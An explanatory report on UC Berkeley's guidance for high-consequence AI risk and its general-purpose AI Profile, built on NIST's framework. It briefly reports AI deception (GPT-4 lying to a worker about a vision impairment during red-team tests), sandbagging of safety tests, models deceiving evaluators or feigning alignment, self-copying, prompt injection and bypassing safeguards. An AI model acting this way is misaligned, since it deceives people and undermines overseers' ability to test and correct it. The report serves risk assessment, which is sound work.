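# UC Berkeley's guidance on managing high-consequence and catastrophic AI risks

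## What the Berkeley guidance is and the framework it builds on

Since 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have published voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify, assess and limit the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes a catastrophe for society. The researchers include Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, and the work is based at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). The guidance is for companies that develop or deploy AI, people who evaluate those companies' systems, and bodies that set AI standards. It adds detail to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

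The guidance consists mainly of two documents. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offers advice for any AI system that could do harm on a very large scale. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* (the Profile), which CLTC first published in 2023, is for a narrower audience, the developers of foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks.

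A recurring concern in the 2022 paper is correlated robustness failure, where the same fault appears at once in many applications because they all rely on one model. The authors were also concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disinformation campaigns, and the prospect that AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable. They treated catastrophe as connected to ordinary harm to individuals, since many small harms can add up to a large one if they are correlated.

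### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 but did not make it binding. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* describes the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI. According to *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on NIST's AI resource site, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

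NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of an organisation. Map covers identifying risks in context, Measure covers assessing and tracking them, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then move on to Map, which should give them enough information to decide initially whether to go ahead with a system.

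Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered outcomes called subcategories. Map 5, for instance, covers impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. Under Map 5.1, an organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and size of each impact. The framework gets little more specific than this. Map 5.1 has no scale for size, no time horizon and no list of impacts to look for. The Berkeley guidance attaches its own steps to subcategories like this one, so that a company already using the framework can see where each step belongs.

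NIST itself provides more detail in the Playbook, a companion resource with suggested actions, references and documentation advice for every subcategory. NIST (2022) announced the first complete version on 30 March 2023. The Playbook is also voluntary, and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF even if it has adopted very little of it.

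A profile is a version of the framework for one setting, application or technology. It reflects the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of whoever uses it, according to the NIST definition reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. CLTC's Profile follows the same format but, as a university publication, does not carry NIST's authority.

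### The gap, and what Berkeley told NIST

In a 2021 concept paper for the framework, NIST mentioned "low probability, high consequence effects" of AI and the need to keep ever more powerful systems aligned with human intentions. It also said it wanted guidance that organisations could act on and adopt widely. Barrett and colleagues concluded that NIST was open to addressing catastrophic risks but needed someone to turn the principles into instructions, and they assumed the agency might lack the resources to do so itself. They still saw this gap after version 1.0 appeared. The framework prompted users to think about societal risks, but it discussed catastrophic risks mostly as a challenge and gave little detailed guidance on them.

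The Berkeley researchers had by then commented on every stage of the drafting. The fullest surviving statement of what they wanted is UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, which Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman, Nonnecke and Mark Nitzberg signed on 28 September 2022. They asked NIST to keep a passage under which development and deployment should stop in some of the highest-risk cases, including those where "catastrophic risks are present". To show that this had precedent, they traced a chain of references through NIST's older publications. The agency's Cybersecurity Framework refers to a catalogue of security controls, which refers to a guide on risk assessment, whose impact scale already includes a "catastrophic adverse effect".

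NIST kept the passage in version 1.0 of the framework but changed it. It now says that when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as catastrophic risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The framework is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Under Map 1.5, each organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance, so developers decide for themselves when the instruction to stop applies to them.

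Other requests had mixed results. Between its first and second drafts, NIST narrowed two subcategories, one on measuring risks and one on responding to them, from all enumerated risks to "the most significant risks". UC Berkeley objected that an organisation should decide what to do about every risk it has identified, even if it decides to accept the risk. The final Measure 1.1 partly addresses this objection, as organisations start with the most significant risks but document any they will not or cannot measure. Manage 1.3 still covers only risks that the organisation deems high priority.

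The researchers also wanted the Map subcategories to mention misuse cases, the ways an attacker or an ordinary user could cause harm with a system, on purpose or by accident. Neither Map 1.1 nor Map 5.1 contains the term in version 1.0, although NIST's introduction to the Map function refers to risks from use "beyond intended use". Version 1.0 does contain a smaller correction. Berkeley had complained that a line about the safety of the "deployed product" could suggest that testing can wait until after release, and the final text refers to the system "to be deployed". Because so many organisations commented, it is hard to credit any single edit to Berkeley.

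### How the authors decided what to write

Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to be able to lift their text straight into the framework, and this shaped the 2022 paper more than anything else. They looked for small pieces of guidance that they could draft quickly and that reviewers could check without a long study. A subject went into the proposals for version 1.0 only if the draft on it seemed able to meet every one of their criteria. Otherwise they recommended it for a roadmap of later work. The main criteria were these:

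- Actionable and cheap enough. Reviewers and test users should find the guidance clear, and it should not impose unreasonable costs or hold back beneficial uses of AI.
- Compatible with what organisations already do. That meant enterprise risk management, the process by which many businesses and agencies track risks of all kinds across the whole organisation, and also existing or draft rules such as the ISO 31000 standard on risk management and the EU AI Act.
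- Measurable, or at least documentable. An auditor or a programmer's test should be able to check whether someone had followed the guidance.
- Separable. If NIST rejected one piece, the others should still work.
- Low in downside, which included remaining fit for use over about ten years without becoming harmful in the wrong hands.

The words "or at least documentable" matter most for catastrophic risk. There are no good statistics on events that have never happened, so strictly requiring measurement would have excluded catastrophic risks from the framework. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre had raised a related concern, asking NIST for reasonable steps to take where risk cannot be measured, provided that they did not limit innovation. The Berkeley guidance makes the assessment process checkable even when the risk cannot be measured. It tells assessors not to ignore a scenario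 merely because they cannot yet estimate its probability or consequences, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. It links this advice to Measure 3.2, the subcategory on tracking risks that current techniques cannot easily assess, and suggests using a risk register, in which a company lists the risks it has identified and follows them over time.

Suppose a developer suspects that many hospitals could come to depend on its model and that one fault could disrupt all of them. Even without a credible probability, it can enter the scenario in the risk register, and an auditor can later check whether it did so and whether anyone returned to the entry. A register entry can show that the company considered the risk, but not whether the risk is acceptably small. This weakness is inherent in the criterion, and accepting it seems to have been necessary to include unmeasurable risks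 in a management framework at all.

Concern about cost led the authors to propose that NIST write a profile for large general-purpose models, where a few developers would bear most of the cost. They thought that most AI systems would fit easily into one of a few groups: these large models, applications built on top of them, and small stand-alone systems with a narrow purpose. Developers of applications would have a little to do under the profile, and it would not cover stand-alone products such as a spam filter. The proposal had a precedent in NIST's cybersecurity profiles, some of which deal with one industry and others with a problem that many industries share, such as ransomware.

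This profile was the main item on the roadmap. The authors also listed subjects that needed more research, including how to measure whether a system's goals match its designers' intentions, how general its abilities are, and how far it could improve itself. These are close to the centre of many people's worries about AI catastrophe, so it is a little awkward that the method put them off. The 2022 paper's impact scale does count misspecified goals and self-improvement as warning signs, but it gives assessors no procedure for measuring them. In a footnote, the authors said they might draft guidance on such subjects themselves if NIST did not put them on its own roadmap, with a focus on a profile for general-purpose AI. CLTC published its Profile the following year.

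### Why voluntary guidance might matter

The case for putting so much effort into a voluntary document rests on soft law, meaning norms and standards that are not binding but that courts, insurers and regulators may take into account. Barrett and colleagues described two ways soft law can gain force. A court or an insurer might expect a developer in a high-stakes field to show reasonable use of the AI RMF as part of due care, the precautions fairly expected of a responsible organisation. Or a legislator might make the standard binding on a particular industry.

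Their model for the first route was NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary. NIST has described profiles under that framework, together with the plans for carrying them out, as "strong artifacts for demonstrating due care". The comparison is reasonable, but the authors gave only weak evidence for it. The quotation is NIST's view of its own product, and they cited no court judgment or insurance contract that depended on the Cybersecurity Framework, let alone on the AI RMF. They were suitably cautious, writing only that insurers or courts "may" expect such use.

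The argument is also stronger for NIST's text than for Berkeley's. A plaintiff could argue that a careful developer follows the national standards agency, but it is harder to argue that one follows a university paper unless NIST refers to it or the industry adopts it. The guidance's record of adoption therefore directly affects how much it can achieve.

### The documents in order, and the revision of the framework

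| Date | Berkeley | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to April 2022 | Comments on the request for information, concept paper and initial draft | |
| June 2022 | First public version of the 2022 paper | |
| 28 September 2022 | Comments on the second draft and the initial Playbook | |
| 26 January 2023 | | AI RMF 1.0 |
| 23 February 2023 | Revision of the 2022 paper to fit version 1.0 | |
| 30 March 2023 | | First complete Playbook |
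| 2023 | Profile, first version, for general-purpose AI | |
| 26 July 2024 | | Generative AI Profile |
| January 2025 | Profile, version 1.1 | |
| February 2026 | Agentic Profile, for AI systems that plan and act with little supervision | |

The framework that the guidance builds on is now changing. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The other two subjects have clearer counterparts in version 1.0, where Govern 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and Measure 2.12 covers environmental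 impact.

The Berkeley guidance attaches its advice on catastrophic risk to other parts of the framework, so the instruction alone need not affect it. A broader rewrite could, because new numbering would break the cross-references to subcategories such as Map 5.1, and a change to the passage on stopping development would remove some of the official support for Berkeley's approach. The timing also undermines the drafting criteria. Barrett and colleagues had assumed about ten years between framework updates, although they noted that NIST had updated its Cybersecurity Framework after four. The White House asked for changes to the AI RMF after two and a half.

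By June 2026 NIST had posted a notice on the main page of its *AI Risk Management Framework* that version 1.0 was under revision. In August it still described the new version as in progress and said that an updated Playbook would follow. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

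On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey explained in *AI by any other name* that the change leaves existing legal definitions as they were for now. A day later, NIST's landing page on AI, first posted in 2017, had the new title *Super intelligence* but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The subcategory numbers in the Berkeley documents refer to version 1.0 of that framework.

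## How the 2022 paper identifies and rates catastrophic risks

Barrett and colleagues' 2022 paper presents its guidance in roughly the order a developer would need it. The developer lists what people might do with a system, decides what the risk assessment should cover, and rates the possible impacts. It also checks for harm to human rights and reports its findings. Many steps include the words "consider" or "as appropriate", so two companies can follow the procedure with very different amounts of effort.

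### Listing uses and misuses

The developer starts with the system's intended use and looks for other possible uses. Some will be beneficial, and either the company will want to pursue them or its customers will try them anyway. The search is partly for business opportunities, but it also affects safety, because a system that looks low-risk in its intended use may need a different assessment once someone applies it to something more sensitive.

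The developer then looks for ways the system could be misused, whether accidentally or maliciously. For each case, it asks whether someone could attack the system this way or use the system to attack someone else. It can draw on published catalogues of attacks and failures, such as ATLAS, an AI catalogue maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The paper also recommends that companies provide a hotline or web form for staff and outsiders to report misuse, and that people who report it be protected.

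Product, operations, user-experience, policy and ethics staff help identify both beneficial uses and misuse cases. Security staff join them for misuse cases, and marketing and sales staff for beneficial uses. The team should look for beneficial uses at least during planning and design, and for misuse cases at every major stage until the company retires the system. It revisits both lists at the next chosen milestone or within a year, whichever comes first.

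The company adds misuse cases to its risk register and its analysis of security threats. Managers also decide which uses to forbid and which need extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI described several kinds of possible misuse when it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The authors say this list "apparently" informed the uses that OpenAI later prohibited for GPT-3.

Starting early matters most for general-purpose models. A developer can assess the underlying model while it is still easy to change, before anyone knows every product that others will build on it. The list can also show which sectors might come to depend on the model and so fail together.

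### Setting the scope

When companies assess risks, they often focus mainly on risks to themselves. The 2022 paper covers harm to a company's operations, reputation and finances, but also harm to other organisations, individuals, vulnerable groups and society. Harm to society includes the loss of a critical infrastructure sector, threats to economic and national security, and damage to democratic institutions, quality of life or the environment.

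The 2022 paper appeals partly to companies' self-interest, since harm to society can cost a company sales or expose it to lawsuits. This is a good argument for avoiding scandals, but it is weaker for the worst disasters because a company can lose no more than it owns. Self-interest therefore gives a company little more reason to prevent a national catastrophe than to prevent an accident just large enough to bankrupt it.

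The team should keep severe scenarios that it cannot yet measure, as well as those that seem improbable or have no precedent, which the authors call "Black Swan" events. For powerful or general-purpose systems, the team should also consider whether its answers would change if it looked beyond the next year, because some impacts may appear, or become much larger, only after a system has been in use for a long time. The team writes down in advance which events should trigger a reassessment, such as evidence that a safeguard is not working or the arrival of much more powerful AI systems earlier than expected.

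This part of the 2022 paper is for organisations that already plan substantial risk assessments and for those that build or deploy potentially high-risk systems. It does not call for this much work on every system. A company with many products could condense it into a few screening questions and fully assess only the products that seem most dangerous.

### Rating the impact

The 2022 paper takes its rating scale almost word for word from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which covers information security. The aim was to make ratings of AI risks consistent with those cybersecurity teams already produce.

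| Rating | Expected effect | What this can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | Several effects of the kind listed under "high" |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect | An organisation cannot perform a primary function; major damage or financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Moderate | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but much less effectively; significant damage, loss or injury, with no threat to life |
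| Low | A limited effect | Functions are noticeably less effective; minor damage, loss or harm |
| Very low | A negligible effect | |

The effects can fall on an organisation's operations or assets, on individuals, on other organisations or on the nation. Barrett and colleagues widened "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole". Their main addition, under "high", is a list of catastrophic-risk factors, features of an AI system that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

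- Correlated robustness failures, or other systemic risks, across critical infrastructure or essential services.
- Other effects that build up or coincide across society, such as the same bias against a large part of the population.
- Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one. This includes foundation models and systems that could repeatedly improve the most advanced AI, for instance by writing code or searching for better model designs.
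- Large harms from mis-specified goals, where a system pursues a simple measure that poorly represents what people want. The authors cite social media algorithms that learn to maximise engagement by showing users extremist content or disinformation.

Because the factors describe systems and the scale rates events, an assessor has to imagine an event in which a factor leads to harm. The guidance does not explain whether one factor is enough for a "high" rating. It names foundation models as an example of a factor, so the list is more useful for distinguishing a foundation model from a spam filter than for determining which of two foundation models is more dangerous.

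To explain systemic effects, the authors used five kinds of risk that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had described in comments to NIST:

- Accumulated risk: small harms build up over time into a major one.
- Accrued risk: a severe event is unlikely in the short term but becomes much more likely over a longer period. A 2% chance each year, for instance, comes to about 18% over ten years if the years are independent.
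- Correlation risk: tests of the system reveal no problem, but harm emerges when many users or copies make the same decision.
- Latent risk: harm is small or absent at release and appears later, because conditions or uses change or because a larger version gains new abilities.
- Compounding risk: harm occurs only in combination with another problem or with unexpected conditions.

The categories overlap, and the Future of Life Institute wanted red teams (people who probe a system for weaknesses) to look for these risks both individually and in combination. Its letter also included adversarial risk, in which someone searches for inputs that make a system do harm. Barrett and colleagues left this out of their five categories because assessors could already rate attacks with the NIST scale.

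### Human rights and reporting

The human rights steps draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' 2011 principles for business. A developer checks for effects on rights as early as possible and again at regular intervals. It considers questions that each refer to particular articles of the Declaration, such as whether biased data could lead to unequal treatment, whether a government could use the system for unlawful surveillance, and whether the system could displace workers and lower their standard of living. If it finds a harm, the developer acts to prevent or reduce it, tracks whether the response works, and gives the people affected a way to seek a remedy.

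The authors included steps on human rights partly because violations of individual rights can add up to large-scale harm, and partly because disasters often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. They also thought that aligning future AI with human values should include protecting rights. Human rights were also a practical choice, because states have spent decades negotiating the meaning of terms such as privacy and non-discrimination, and many companies already carry out human rights assessments. In earlier comments to NIST, UC Berkeley had treated human rights and global catastrophes as separate categories, while noting that many real risks belong to more than one.

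Using the human rights check alongside the scale also makes up for a weakness in the scale, which rates harm to individuals as "high" only if it involves death or life-threatening injury. If a system wrongly denied welfare payments to several hundred people, an assessor might well rate the harm no higher than "moderate". A similar error affecting millions could receive a higher rating as a harm to society, but for the smaller group, the assessor is more likely to notice how serious the harm is through the human rights check.

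By the time of deployment, the developer should report the risk factors it has identified. It can keep information about harms to its own operations internal, but it should tell outsiders about possible harms to other people and organisations. It should describe misuse cases in general terms, leaving out details that would help an attacker. After an incident, it should report the severity, the type of harm and as many other details as it can, using the categories of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The developer judges what is "appropriate" to report, so outsiders still depend heavily on its candour.

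### An illustration: one model in hospitals and utilities

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a language model as an office assistant. Three hundred hospitals use it to summarise patient records, and 40 electricity and water utilities use it to sort fault reports and draft instructions for repair crews.

Sales staff report that some hospitals have started using the summaries to decide which patients to treat first, a more sensitive use than the company intended. Security staff point out that an attacker could hide instructions in a document the model reads, or use the model to write convincing emails to utility workers. A user-experience researcher adds that a tired nurse might misuse a summary by accident, copying a dose from it without checking the record.

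When the team sets the scope, it notices that every update to the model reaches all customers at once. It adds a scenario in which an update makes the model misread units of measurement, so patient summaries contain wrong doses and repair instructions contain wrong pressure settings. Staff would probably notice the errors in the first year, because they would still remember how to work without the model, but fewer might notice after five years. The team decides to reassess the risk if the number of customers passes 500 or if a hospital fails an exercise in working without the model.

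A wrong dose can kill, so the impact is at least "high". The team chooses "very high" because deaths in many hospitals could coincide with failures at utilities. A faulty software update released by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike in July 2024 is a partial precedent. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34%. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48. A model that keeps producing plausible but wrong doses could be harder to notice than an outage, and so do harm for longer before anyone turned it off.

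The team is considering using another company's model to check the summaries, but this may protect patients less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. Exam questions differ greatly from hospital records, so the team would have to test the two models together on realistic records before relying on the second one.

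The human rights check adds the question of whether errors are more common in the records of patients who speak a minority language. The entry in the risk register might then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An update makes the model misread units for all customers |
| People and bodies at risk | Patients, hospitals, utilities and the households they serve |
| Catastrophic-risk factor | Correlated failure across essential services |
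| Impact | Very high: deaths and utility failures could coincide |
| Likelihood | Unknown |
| Safeguards | Test doses and units before each update; release it to a few customers first |
| Reassessment | Every year, at 500 customers, or after a failed exercise |
| Reporting | Warn hospitals and utilities before deployment |

### Problems with the scale

The "unknown" in the register matters because the scale covers only how bad an event would be. Barrett and colleagues provide no matching scale for probability, so the team would probably turn to the rest of SP 800-30, where NIST rates likelihood separately and combines it with impact in a table. Suppose the team guesses that such an update would happen less than once in ten years but would almost certainly do harm if it did. The overall likelihood is then "low", and combining it with a "very high" impact gives a "moderate" risk. If the team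 had rated the impact as "high", the risk would be "low", the same as for a minor loss that occurs more than a hundred times a year.

NIST offers these tables as a starting point that organisations can adapt. It also advises giving higher priority to risks closely linked to others, which would raise the hospital scenario's priority. Berkeley's rule about unmeasured risks at least keeps the scenario on the register, but the authors largely left limits on acceptable risk to the profile they proposed for general-purpose AI.

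The team could estimate the likelihood of an ordinary outage from records. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla, a company that collects data on internet services, analysed user complaints about AI services. Ookla counted a day as disrupted when complaints about a service exceeded ten times its daily median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. The average of about 13 days per service would put outages in NIST's "high" band for likelihood if that rate continued all year, although Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. These complaints give little indication of how often an update might silently corrupt doses.

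The upper ratings also cover too wide a range of harm. A large financial loss to one company and an accident that kills thousands of people are both rated "high". The top rating, "very high", requires several severe effects, whatever their size, so a company's loss of both its main business and most of its money could qualify even if no one outside the company was hurt.

The authors partly addressed this by allowing companies to use quantitative estimates instead of the scale. For general-purpose models, they suggested following the initial rating with an estimate of deaths or quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. Such estimates can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another. Even a rough range of 50 to 5,000 deaths distinguishes the hospital scenario from the loss of a large contract. The authors acknowledged that estimates of rare events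 have serious limitations, especially when they rest on expert judgment. A simpler remedy, which NIST allows, is to rate harm to the company and harm to society separately.

Two competent assessors could still rate the impact of the hospital scenario differently. One might expect staff to catch the wrong doses and choose "moderate", while the other expects deaths and chooses "high". NIST warns that experts can reach very different results unless each rating has a clear definition or good examples. In a footnote, Barrett and colleagues recommended that NIST replace "serious" and "significant" in the description of "moderate", to place it more evenly between "low" and "high", but they kept both words in their own version for consistency with NIST.

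NIST also recommends writing down the reasons for each rating. In this case the notes would show that the assessors disagree about whether hospital staff would notice the error. The company could test whether staff notice by planting wrong doses in a training exercise.

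## What the Profile asks developers of general-purpose AI to do

The current version of the Profile, 1.1, is Barrett, Newman and colleagues' *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The Profile treats general-purpose models separately partly because their failures can be correlated. These models also make malicious work, such as disinformation, easier, and they continue to show unexpected abilities and weaknesses.

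The Profile is mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models. It covers open and closed models, including research models and those a company keeps for its own staff, since anyone with access could misuse them.

CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, a University of California announcement, calls version 1.1 the first annual update. This version shifts the focus from whole AI systems to the models underneath them and adds actions from NIST's generative AI profile. It also includes more about models that manipulate people or deliberately underperform in safety tests (sandbagging). It postpones detailed guidance on AI agents, which CLTC later covered in the Agentic Profile.

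Barrett and colleagues describe nine steps as the minimum for anyone using the Profile and leave the rest of its guidance optional. They also want developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. The Profile is voluntary, but in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the power to enforce them.

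### Dividing the work

Companies should first settle who does what (Govern 2.1). A company is responsible for a task if it has the information or ability to address a risk, if it could develop that ability, or if it is much better placed to do so than others in the supply chain. The model's developer therefore runs the tests that need access to the model or its training data, and tells its customers what they need to know. A company building a product on the model assesses the risks of that use and reports serious faults to the developer. If it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it should consider taking on some of the developer's duties, because the new version may have abilities that the original lacked.

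Several companies may be able to act on the same risk, and each could assume that another already has. A contract that assigns each test to one of them would prevent this. The Profile also suggests "three lines of defence" within a company. Researchers manage the risks of their own work and answer to the chief executive, while a risk team and an internal audit team each report to the board.

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron. An outsider checking this step would look for a document that names a person for each task, and for board papers showing that the risk team reports to the board. They would also read the company's correspondence with customers to see whether customers received test results when they asked for them.

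The developer then lists foreseeable uses and misuses (Map 1.1) and considers whether any could cause severe harm (Map 5.1). These steps follow the 2022 procedure and use its impact scale, but add more warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, large-scale job losses, and situational awareness, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues expect the impact to be greater when more of these factors are present, especially if they interact, but have no scoring system yet.

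Heron's team worries most that inexperienced criminals could use the model to break into company networks. Good evidence that the team followed these steps would be a list started before training, with ratings, reasons and dated additions as tests revealed new abilities. If every entry dated from the week of release, the list probably had little influence on the model.

### Deciding how much risk is too much

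Under Map 1.5, a developer decides in advance what level of risk would make it stop. The Profile recommends a policy against risks with a "substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". The limit can be a number, a description or both, and it should reflect what both society and the company find unacceptable. For models that may have unknown abilities, the Profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, as in other kinds of engineering.

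As one example, the Profile says a company might refuse to develop or deploy an AI agent that could cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways nobody could adequately prevent or detect. This is more specific than NIST's text, but a company still has to decide what "substantial" and "adequately" mean.

A month after version 1.1, members of the same team published a fuller proposal, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and the paper offered companies and governments a way to start. The paper's first draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous abilities. After workshops and comments, the team added harms that can build up gradually,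 such as discrimination.

| Risk category | Proposed threshold, in short |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, outpace defences, or expose new kinds of target |
| Autonomy | It can copy itself, carry out critical steps in improving AI models, or substantially speed up sensitive research |
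| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxicity | It produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
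| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups with no means to live |

A developer could test for some of these before release, such as deception. The last one depends partly on whether a government provides income support, which no test of a model can reveal. The table also lists self-copying as a threshold, even though Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin by setting the threshold for autonomy several levels before a model can copy itself.

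The guidance's principles are more useful for designing a test. An evaluator should compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with an ordinary source, usually the internet. The guidance gives a 10% improvement in a measure such as accuracy as an example of an effect that is detectable but less than significant. It advises against treating every detectable effect as intolerable, because companies would then have a reason not to look for small ones. A small effect should lead to more testing instead.

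For models whose weights will be public, the paper suggests staying well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. For discrimination, the paper treats a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between the outcomes of different groups as typically a sign of little disparity, provided that evaluators also check people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Other examples have placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers.

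The Profile also says companies should set some thresholds without counting a model's safeguards, since users can often bypass them with clever prompts or remove them by fine-tuning. It asks companies to consult governments and people outside AI when setting limits on harm to society, and cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

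Most of the Berkeley proposals are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns how much more harm people should expect as a result. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that AI must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. People object to an AI system that can write malicious code because of the damage it might do, and a risk threshold limits that damage directly. However, risk thresholds are harder to use, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of their paper.

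The example of Heron shows how difficult this is. Suppose its developer won't accept an increase of more than one percentage point in the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It assumes that ten inexperienced groups attempt such an attack each year and that Heron would double each group's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The annual chance of at least one success would rise from about 1% to about 2%, so the increase would be roughly at the limit. If 100 groups tried, however, the chance would rise from about 10% to 18%, an increase far over the limit. The estimate therefore depends on how many groups attempt an attack, which the developer can't test the way it can test how much Heron helps a novice.

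Raman and colleagues make a similar objection. They argue that risk estimates for rare events rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very wide range instead of a clear threshold. They accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend combining several kinds of evidence. This seems right, but setting a capability threshold also takes guesswork. Someone has to decide how much help to criminals is too much, and that depends on assumptions about how many criminals there are and what they would do. A risk estimate at least makes those assumptions visible, so others can challenge them.

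Heron's developer uses its risk estimate to choose a testable capability threshold. Heron must not raise novices' success rate in a simulated break-in more than 20 percentage points above that of novices who have only the internet. An outsider would want to see the company's reasons for choosing 20 points and proof that it chose the figure before seeing any results. A record of later changes matters just as much, because a company under pressure to release a model could raise the limit.

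There is still no agreement on the right thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reported that companies' published capability thresholds differed substantially, making it hard for outsiders to compare them or verify whether a model had crossed one. They warned of a race to the bottom if companies had no common minimum.

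### Testing the model

The Profile calls for red teams to find out whether a model is near a threshold (Measure 1.1). One of its examples comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Testers instructed the model to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers hadn't specifically told it to lie, and a standard test of its knowledge would probably not have shown that it might lie.

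Barrett and colleagues recommend testing an early version of a model before fine-tuning and then testing the final version, since fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses. They advise working with independent red teams where appropriate and quote Anthropic's guideline that experts should spend more than 100 hours probing a model in each field of concern. A brief test can give false assurance. Raman's team suggests saving money by starting with a standard set of questions and bringing in a red team if the score indicates dangerous ability.

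Heron's developer tests it with 200 novices, with its safeguards off. Of the 100 with only the internet, 30 complete the simulated break-in, compared with 41 of the 100 who also have Heron. The difference of 11 percentage points is well under the limit of 20, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 24. Raman and colleagues describe two possible rules for such cases. Heron passes if the developer compares the average with the limit, but fails if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. They recommend a larger study when the interval includes the limit, so the developer repeats the test with 300 people in each group. The success rates stay the same, the interval narrows to about 3 to 19, and Heron passes under both rules.

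The company should also track risks that it can't measure (Measures 1.1 and 3.2), and the Profile suggests using the risk register described earlier. One such risk is that training makes a model appear to share its developers' aims when it doesn't. According to the Profile, techniques for examining a model's inner workings could not yet rule this out in 2025, so it asks developers of the most capable models to put the risk on the register. After release, the company should watch how people use the model and what they report about it online, and repeat the assessment if users discover important new abilities.

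An outsider assessing the tests would ask which version the red team used, whether its safeguards were on, how long the testers had and who paid them. The best evidence for the register is a series of dated reviews, including some that led to a new test or safeguard.

### Scaling up and releasing in stages

Under Manage 1.3 of the Profile, developers of the most advanced models should increase the computing power used for training only in steps, for example by no more than tripling it each time, and test the model after every step. This is meant to reveal a dangerous ability while it is still weak and easier to deal with.

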